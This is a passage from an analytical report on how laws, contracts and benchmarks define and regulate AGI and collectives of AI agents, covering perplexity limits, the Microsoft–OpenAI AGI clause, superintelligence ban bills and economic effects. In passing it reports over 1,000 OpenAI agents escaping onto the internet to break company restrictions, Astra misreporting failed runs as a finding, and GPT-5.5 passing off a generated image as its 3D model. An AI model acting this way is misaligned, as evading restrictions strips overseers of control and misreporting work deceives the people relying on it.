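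Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers should not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman backed such limits in their essay for OpenAI and proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each further step.

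Davidmanheim noticed that loss per token isn't comparable between models that divide text differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and shorter tokens are easier to predict. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Developers can fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, provided they all use the same text.

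Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. The table gives Kaplan's examples, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

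| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网.

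Ivanov used 19 reasoning models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models overall. If this held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, especially if a cap made companies put all their effort into other methods. Even so, Kaplan considers loss a far better metric than total training compute, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*.

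Perplexity misses even more about a collective, because it is a property of the base model before anyone adds tools, memory or other agents. Astra had the same perplexity when it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 as when it scored 99.9%, and 10,000 copies of a model have the same perplexity as one. The office assistant has 40 perplexities, with no obvious way to combine them. Its invoice reader might be very bad at predicting the computer code on which OpenAI measures its models, and so easily comply with any limit.

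Pachocki's best argument is that most methods for building AI products are "harnessing" intelligence from pretraining. If that is right, a limit on the base model also limits what any team of agents can do with it. Anthropic's experiment with groups of four agents provides some support, because groups of its strongest model pooled their information correctly far more often than groups of weaker models. A perplexity limit would therefore probably hold back teams that depend on a leading model. It would not measure how much a team using a model below the limit had gained from a better harness or another 1,000 agents.

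### Rules for the company

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last describes a whole company, including its staff, processors and all its agents.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies rather than individual models. They thought that thresholds for single models would become outdated as developers found ways to improve AI other than larger training runs. Regulators also need to know things that they can't learn from any one model, such as how a company guards its secrets, uses AI internally and decides what to release. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that the rules might apply to companies that spend above a certain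 amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. Banking supervisors similarly oversee whole banks, since a bank's safety depends on more than its individual loans.

This approach suits collectives because a company cannot avoid it by dividing one model into 40, since it still pays for all 40. It also covers teams of agents that a company uses only internally.

Whether Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover the company behind the office assistant depends on the threshold, however. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100 chips, training the 40 models would take about 54 million chip-hours, which would cost $108 million at $2 an hour. The real bill would be higher, since chips rarely run at full speed, but a company that did little else could stay well below $1 billion a year. A company that assembled its assistant from other people's models would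 spend even less. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but that would subject many firms with harmless products to regulation. The proposal is better suited to the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI than to everyone who might assemble it. It does little about an open network, in which every owner may be small.

Outsiders have begun to assess companies in this way without any law requiring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted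 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust. A public regulator with legal powers could see such evidence without publishing it.

### Rules for the product

Regulators could instead judge whatever a customer uses, as the EU already does for high-risk systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage its risks, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible, no matter how many models the software contains or how much computing power is behind them.

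These duties depend on what a product is for, which makes them awkward to apply to an assistant meant for any office task. The assistant's maker could say in its instructions that customers must not use it to rank job applicants. A customer that did so anyway could legally become the provider and take on the duties, despite knowing much less than the maker about the 40 models. A small firm that types "which of these five people should we interview?" into a chat window is unlikely to realise this.

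Testing the whole product is practical only if inspectors don't try to test every combination of its parts. Forty specialists can form 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three, and about a trillion groups of all sizes. An inspector would have to give the assembled assistant a varied sample of tasks and accept that some combinations will go untested. A rule for products also does not cover a system without customers, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used internally on a problem it chose.

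### Liability for what happens

A court can award damages without deciding whether it is dealing with a model, a system or an AGI. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and injured people can claim against its maker without proving negligence. The directive's rules on defects and shared liability are especially relevant to collectives. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to learn after it goes on sale and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

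A company could therefore be liable for assembling 40 sound components into a dangerous product. This partly solves the problem of the misleading financial report, where each agent could show that it had done its own job. But the directive protects individuals and covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. If the assistant misreads an invoice and a firm pays €100,000 to the wrong account, the firm will have to rely on its contract or on national law.

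Liability also deters a company only up to what it can pay. A company with €200 million in assets that causes €10 billion in damage will cover 2% of it and go bankrupt. Compulsory insurance could raise that share, and would give an insurer a reason to examine the assembled system before it caused damage. The insurer would still have to decide which parts to test together, and the compute thresholds don't help with that decision.

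## Laws and contracts that use the words "AGI" and "superintelligence"

Laws based on counts of arithmetic operations apply whether or not AGI exists, but some legal texts use the words "AGI" or "superintelligence", and a few attach serious consequences to them. For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In September 2026, two members of Congress proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who develop superintelligence. Applying such texts requires someone to decide whether a system is AGI or superintelligence, which is especially difficult when the system is a collective.

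### Microsoft's licence and the AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but thought that building a product would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The resulting clause would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' later announcements.

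The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract worth billions. The companies later tried defining AGI by a sum of money, and then relying on a panel of experts, before dropping the clause.

| Date | What would count as AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No test announced; the charter speaks of systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights |
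| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, once an independent expert panel has verified it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods (until 2030 at the latest) |
| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The charter's definition could include a collective, but the licence covered technologies, so it is unclear whether Microsoft would have kept its rights to the parts of a collective that counted as AGI. Suppose OpenAI had built AGI from 40 specialist models and an orchestrator, none of which was AGI alone. OpenAI could argue that the whole system was AGI and that Microsoft had lost its rights to all of it. Microsoft could answer that each part was still pre-AGI technology. It could then keep the 40 models and write its own orchestrator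 to get an equivalent system, losing almost nothing if the original orchestrator was only a few lines of ordinary code.

A team of copies raises the same problem. If 10,000 copies of a model could do most economically valuable work and one copy could not, OpenAI might have declared that it had reached AGI because of what the team could do. Microsoft could have replied that its licence covered the model and that it was free to run as many copies as it liked. An open network would have been even further from what the companies had in mind, since OpenAI's models might be only some of its members.

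The profit test comes from an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies. As Willison recounts, The Information reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A collective could pass this test because the number of models earning the money doesn't matter. But unrelated products could also pass if their combined profits were large enough. For example, a chatbot able to earn $60 billion and a programming tool able to earn $40 billion would together reach $100 billion, even if they never interacted.

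A real general intelligence, on the other hand, might fail the test. If three rivals released equally capable systems in the same month, competition could push prices down to cost and leave none of them with much profit. The test also depends on the "ability" to generate profits, which somebody would have to forecast. A system that earned $8 billion a year would take twelve and a half years to reach $100 billion, and it is hard to say when in that period it would have become AGI.

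In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI at Microsoft's expense, but it did not settle what the experts should look for. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not quote it. If the definition was still the profit test, the experts would mainly have had to check financial figures. If it was closer to the charter's definition, they would have faced the same disputes that have arisen over classifying GPT-6 Astra, including which harness to use and whether to credit a team of agents or the model they all run on.

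The answer could have been worth a lot of money. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026). If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, it would pay Microsoft $10 billion annually.

On 27 April 2026, two months after confirming the definition, the companies replaced the clause with fixed dates. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* describes OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI can also now sell its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear first on Microsoft's.

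Dates are much easier to apply than a definition, and the 2032 date stays the same however agents are arranged. But the companies also gave up the clause's apparent purpose. In 2019 OpenAI meant to license only what came before AGI. Under the new terms, if OpenAI builds AGI in 2031, Microsoft will have a licence to that too.

Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era in September, four months after the clause ended. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have called in the panel, so lawyers at both companies would have had good reason to read his remarks closely. Without the clause, he could leave it to users to decide whether Astra was AGI, and nobody's licence was affected.

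In February 2024, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, asked a court to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. His first complaint against OpenAI argued that it was, and that it therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit in June, before the court had ruled on the point. Hendrycks and colleagues later placed GPT-4 far short of AGI. *Musk v. OpenAI*, the federal case he began that August, rested mainly on the claim that OpenAI's leaders had broken promises to run it as a non-profit for the public's benefit, which a court can decide without knowing what AGI is.

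### A ban that may include AGI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

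The sponsors' summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is an unusually low bar, since "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that surpasses even AGI (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, defined AGI in almost the same words, as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

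The summary's ban would therefore include AGI. If Brockman is right that Astra can reasonably be called the first AGI, the ban would cover Astra, which OpenAI released that day, and the new department would have to supervise its destruction.

The sponsors may not have intended this. Their press release of the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Reports on the finished bill also describe the higher threshold. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it must exceed human cognitive ability.

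An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), sets more conditions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Under the bill, superintelligence must combine three traits. One also uses the words "match or exceed". The other two are the ability to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments and the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

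| Definition of superintelligence | Compared with people | Range | Other traits required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks | None |
| Their bill of 23 September, as Stan reports it | Exceeds | Most domains or tasks | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Matches or exceeds | Most domains or tasks | Long autonomous work; potential to modify itself out of human control |

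Sanders and Casar's texts also have a second, separate definition, based on the power to disempower humanity.

The wording of these definitions affects which systems they cover. Suppose testers divide cognitive work into 100 domains. An improved office assistant does at least as well as people in 65 of them and better than people in 30, but it acts only when a user asks it to. The summary's definition covers the assistant, because 65 domains are surely a broad range. The definition that Stan reports does not, because the assistant does better than people in only 30 domains, which is not most of them. Hawley and Blumenthal's does not either, because the assistant matches people in most domains but does not work autonomously.

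Even the higher threshold could include AGI, because "human cognitive performance" doesn't specify which humans. If it means a typical adult, the ban would cover a system that did most things slightly better than that adult, even if many experts outperformed it. The ban would be limited to what most people call superintelligence only if the comparison were with the best human in each domain. On Morris and colleagues' scale, two levels lie between a system that matches the median skilled adult and one that outperforms everyone. A legislator could remove much of the doubt by naming a percentile, but someone would still have to choose the tasks.

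### Whether the definitions reach a group of agents

The sponsors had groups of agents in mind. Their press release cites an incident that became public in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The sponsors say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

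Yet the summary's first definition concerns "an artificial intelligence system", and the summary does not define "system". The office assistant fits the word easily because it has one owner and one chat window, but a network of agents with many owners does not. Under a general rule of US law, singular words in a statute include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. This may not help much, because a ban on systems that each exceed human ability would not obviously cover systems that do so only together.

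The proposal's summary also covers any system that somebody could "easily" modify to have the forbidden abilities, and Hawley and Blumenthal's definition has a similar phrase. Adding a harness can be easy and have a large effect, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A company might therefore break the ban just by owning models that it could quickly connect. Taken literally, this wording is too broad, because any harmless specialist system might be the last component that somebody else needs to build a banned one.

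The penalties apply to people who try to circumvent the ban as well as to those who violate it. A prosecutor could use the circumvention provision against a company that split a forbidden system into 40 models to stay within the law, but not against an open network that became superintelligent without anyone planning it, because nobody would have tried to circumvent the ban.

The second definition suits such a network better. It covers AI systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever else they can do. A group of agents that specialised in hacking, finance and persuasion might meet it even if the group were bad at most other work. This definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, and it avoids the argument about general intelligence. But inspectors could hardly test for the whole ability directly, so they would have to infer it from smaller tests, which would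 have to cover groups of agents.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. If the bill does ban it, the ban could affect collectives well before they reach human-level ability. For example, an office assistant that trains a new specialist whenever it meets an unfamiliar task is modifying its own functions. This learning would be the best reason to call the assistant generally intelligent, and it might be illegal whether or not anyone agreed that the assistant was.

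### Definitions with and without penalties

Under the Sanders–Casar proposal, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which the sponsors do not define in their summary.

Penalties like these require a clear definition. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. An engineer who connects two permitted models cannot easily know whether the result matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in this respect, because inspectors can measure uranium enrichment.

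Published criticism has mostly been about the ban itself. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and points out that the bill would not pause all AI. How much the two sides disagree depends on how the banned AI is defined. ITIF's objection is strong if the ban covers AI that matches people, since that would rule out an artificial scientist no better than a human one. A great deal of useful AI would remain legal if the ban covers only AI that outperforms the best people at most tasks.

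The Alliance for Secure AI, which favours limits on AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti still thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses the word "superintelligence" much more cautiously, because no penalty depends on it. The bill's duties apply to developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who failed to do so, or released such a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

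The definition of superintelligence only determines what the department would study. The department would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including nationalisation. An imprecise definition does little harm here because, if officials waste a month on a system that turns out to be limited, the mistake would not send anyone to prison.

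The bill also defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". This could make its threshold stricter for collectives than California's, which applies to each model separately. If a court treated the office assistant as one program, the 2 × 10²⁶ operations used to train its 40 models would exceed the threshold. The company would argue that it had trained the models but never the program itself. An open network would probably fall outside the definition, since it is not a particular program or tool. The Secretary of Energy could propose a better definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

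The bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which a system operates beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended. If the office assistant taught itself a card game that nobody had planned for, that would be evidence of general intelligence, but it would also be a loss of control under a literal reading of this definition. The programme is supposed to collect data on how likely such incidents are, so its testers would need to separate welcome unplanned behaviour from dangerous behaviour.

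### A defence committee for an undefined technology

At least one US federal law uses the term "AGI". Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must formulate a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study which technologies could lead to it, and assess how US adversaries might pursue or use it. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), contains the term four times but never defines it. It defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

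The Senate bill on congress.wiki, which would have set up a similar committee, did define AGI, and distinguished it from "narrow artificial intelligence systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains". That distinction would not have settled how to classify the office assistant, because its specialists are narrow systems of this kind but the product as a whole is meant for any office task.

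A committee that studies the future probably does not need a definition of AGI. It can prepare for both a single general model and a network of agents without deciding which of them counts as AGI. Congress specifically told it to look at "agentic algorithms", along with infrastructure and new kinds of chip.

But Congress will find it hard to judge the result. A committee that wanted to write a short report could adopt a demanding definition and conclude that AGI is a long way off. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, see a similar danger in the committee's modest obligations. It has no staff or budget of its own, and it need only meet every three months and report by 31 January 2027. By the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up, no public document showed whether it existed. The Pentagon does not have to announce the committee's creation, so the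 lack of a document is only weak evidence that the deadline was missed.

A precise definition can also miss important systems. Another section of the same act requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users in the department each year. The section excludes systems that the Pentagon uses only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people. A large team of agents could be one such system, because three officers could direct 10,000 agents and the system would still have only three users.

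### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directing federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". According to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), the change applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had given his reason at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

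According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A federal agency that uses software to read invoices may now have to call that software Super Intelligence in its annual report. The new label alone changes neither how well the software works nor the agency's legal duties.

A new legal definition could have more effect. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose one for federal statutes. His deadline was therefore 28 November. But a proposal has no legal force, because only Congress can amend a statute.

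The effect would depend on which definition Congress chose. If it gave "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has now, only the name would change, and the new term would cover even a program that reads invoices. If it chose a demanding definition and also replaced the old term throughout federal law, many rules would stop applying to ordinary AI. For example, a duty to check the AI that screens benefit claims might then apply only if that AI were more intelligent than humans.

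The new name also makes the Sanders–Casar bill harder to discuss. The bill would ban "artificial superintelligence", but the government that would enforce the ban uses nearly the same word for software as simple as a spam filter. A court would apply the bill's own definition, but a voter who reads that Congress may ban superintelligence and that federal agencies are buying more of it could easily be confused.

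## Economic effects and public expectations

US government documents may now describe a spam filter as "Super Intelligence", so voters can't learn anything about jobs or growth from that term. Most definitions of "AGI" are more demanding, but the label helps people predict the economy only if systems that meet a definition affect it differently from systems that don't. There is little sign so far that they do. The main exception is theoretical. AI that could learn any job might affect wages very differently from AI that covers a fixed list of jobs.

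### What an employer pays for

A firm that uses the office assistant to read invoices gets the same benefit whether one model reads them or 41 components do. It cares about the price of each attempt, how often the attempt succeeds and what a failure costs. If *c* is the price, *q* the success rate and *f* the cost of putting a failure right, then

expected cost per job = *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

A firm can work out which of two AI models is cheaper to use without knowing whether either is AGI. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* puts the average cost of a task in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index at $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 and $0.21 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Suppose a firm pays these prices to have each invoice read, and Fable 5 gets 99% of invoices right and Luna 95%. If a mistake costs $20 to fix, the average cost per invoice, including fixes, is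 $2.95 with Fable 5 and $1.21 with Luna. If a mistake costs $200, the averages are $4.75 and $10.21, so Fable 5 is cheaper.

The same goes for GPT-6 Astra, the model that Greg Brockman thinks may be the first AGI. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scored the same on the firm's general index, where Astra used fewer tokens, but not few enough to offset its higher price. In programming, Astra scored two points higher than Sol and cost about the same, because it needed only a third of the tokens. A company could sensibly buy Astra for its programmers and keep Sol for everyone else.

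Tomašev and colleagues expect such calculations to favour groups of agents, and think specialised models might remain slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fell a long way. At the prices above, a firm that sent 90% of its requests to the cheap model and the rest to the expensive one would pay an average of $0.46 per request, 83% less than if it used only the expensive one. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues agree that many tasks do not justify the price of Fable 5.2.

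This is good evidence that businesses will mix cheap and expensive models, but not that the cheap ones will be specialists, because Luna is a smaller general model. A firm with 40 specialists has to test and update every one of them, so the savings in upkeep from using one small general model may outweigh the loss in accuracy.

### How well AI does paid work

Two benchmarks, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measure AI on something close to paid work. The table shows their designs, drawn from the comparison in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), and the highest scores that the developers have published.

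| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations | 240 real freelance projects |
| Typical results | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, floor plans, videos |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What the score counts | Work that experts judge at least as good as a professional's | The same |
| What was tested | Models with a few tools, or a chat product | Whole agent systems |
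| Highest score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI promises judgement and accuracy in "the most demanding professional work" on Astra's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, but its announcement included no GDPval result (EconoTimes, 2026). The omission is strange because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

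The Remote Labor Index is the better guide to collectives. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests of three models, including Fable 5. Each agent had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent played a demanding client and returned the work until it was satisfied or the budget ran out, so the scores measure the performance of small collectives. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index launched. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic reported in November that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Astra 20.8%.

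Clients had paid freelancers about $600 per project on average, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per attempt. If every attempt used the full $150 and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer was paid. At a 41.3% success rate, with the same spending, it would cost about $360. An improvement like that could take work from freelancers without changing anybody's opinion about AGI.

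Neither figure includes the cost of checking which results are acceptable. When the testers tried an AI judge, it approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges approved 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model, and someone had to open the model to notice.

The length of a job did not predict the agents' performance either, as they did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could produce some digital art in minutes that takes people hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can sometimes do quickly. Musicians and illustrators would learn more from the results for their own kinds of work than from the overall score.

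Even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham note that the tasks in both benchmarks come with complete instructions and need no discussion with the client. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating and checking them.

To get closer to real jobs, the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was studying. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real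 work?*, Hong (2026) still found no model that met the standard for employees.

Epoch dropped one task, making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that task. If other employers do the same, AI will take over work one task at a time, as it becomes reliable enough at each.

### Productivity and jobs in late 2026

National statistics do not yet show a dramatic change. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, finds that productivity growth across the economy has not accelerated in the AI era, after adjusting for how fully firms use their workers and equipment (cited in Orrell, 2026, *THE DAILY SCRAPE*). Revenue per worker has risen at the seven largest technology companies but not at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. In an international survey that Orrell also summarises, 78% of firms used AI. Their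 executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over three years and would add 0.6 a year over the next three.

One explanation for the slow start is the *productivity J-curve*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. A firm that adopts a powerful new technology must first redesign its work and retrain its staff. Statistics mostly don't count the value this creates as output. Suppose 100 employees produce €10 million of goods a year, and five of them spend a year reorganising the firm around AI agents. Measured output falls to €9.5 million, so productivity appears to drop by 5%. If the reorganised firm later produces €11 million with the same staff, productivity appears to rise by almost 16%, although part of that gain is a return on the earlier work.

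Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to follow this J-curve, which would keep networks of agents sparse until reorganising around them becomes cheap. The J-curve is a good reason not to infer from weak productivity figures that AI is weak. But people can also use it to excuse any disappointing figure, because nobody can yet observe the later gains. This explanation would be more convincing if the firms that reorganised first began to outperform similar firms that didn't.

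Adoption also depends on factors other than a system's intelligence. Orrell reports World Bank figures showing that 42.7% of US firms use AI, compared with 23.4% of formal firms in India, where progress will depend partly on reliable electricity and broadband. A firm with an unreliable connection gains little from a more general system.

Employment data are mixed. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025. In the survey that Orrell summarises, executives reported almost no net effect of AI on employment over three years, although more than 40% of firms expected future gains or losses. Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI could overstate its effect, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or understate it, because the count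 omits people they never hired.

EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October. However, averages can hide changes in particular occupations. The article also reports an estimate by Jason Furman, a former chairman of the US Council of Economic Advisers, that a team of about ten using AI could do much of the council's analytical work. Neither the finding nor the estimate depends on whether the AI is one model or many.

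### If AI could learn every job

Generality could greatly affect wages. If the office assistant replaces a clerk, the clerk can move to work that none of the assistant's 40 specialist agents covers. If the assistant could learn that work too, and do it more cheaply, the clerk would have no other work to move to.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this difference in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI means AI that can perform every task people can perform. They divide work into small tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. But investment in more machines makes automated work abundant, which raises the value of the work that still needs people. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is stronger.

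A simplified version shows how this works. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *M* the number of machines and *L* the number of workers. A machine is as productive as a worker at any task it can do. Assume also that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as when a finished building needs both wiring and a roof (technically, an elasticity of substitution of one half). Output *Y* and the wage *w* are then given by

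1/*Y* = *a*²/*M* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*

*w* = (*Y*(1 − *a*)/*L*)²

These formulas hold as long as workers earn at least as much as machines. Otherwise some workers go back to competing with machines on automated tasks. Output is then simply *M* + *L*, and each worker earns what a machine earns, which is 1. With 100 workers, the results are:

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
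|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 300 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 90% | 300 | 400 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 90% | 2,700 | 2,500 | 6.25 | 25% |
| 100% | 2,700 | 2,800 | 1.00 | 4% |

When machines become able to do 90% of tasks but their number stays the same, wages fall by more than half. Once there are nine times as many machines, wages rise to almost three times their original level, because people are the bottleneck in the remaining 10%. Automating that last 10% increases output by only 12%, but wages fall by 84%.

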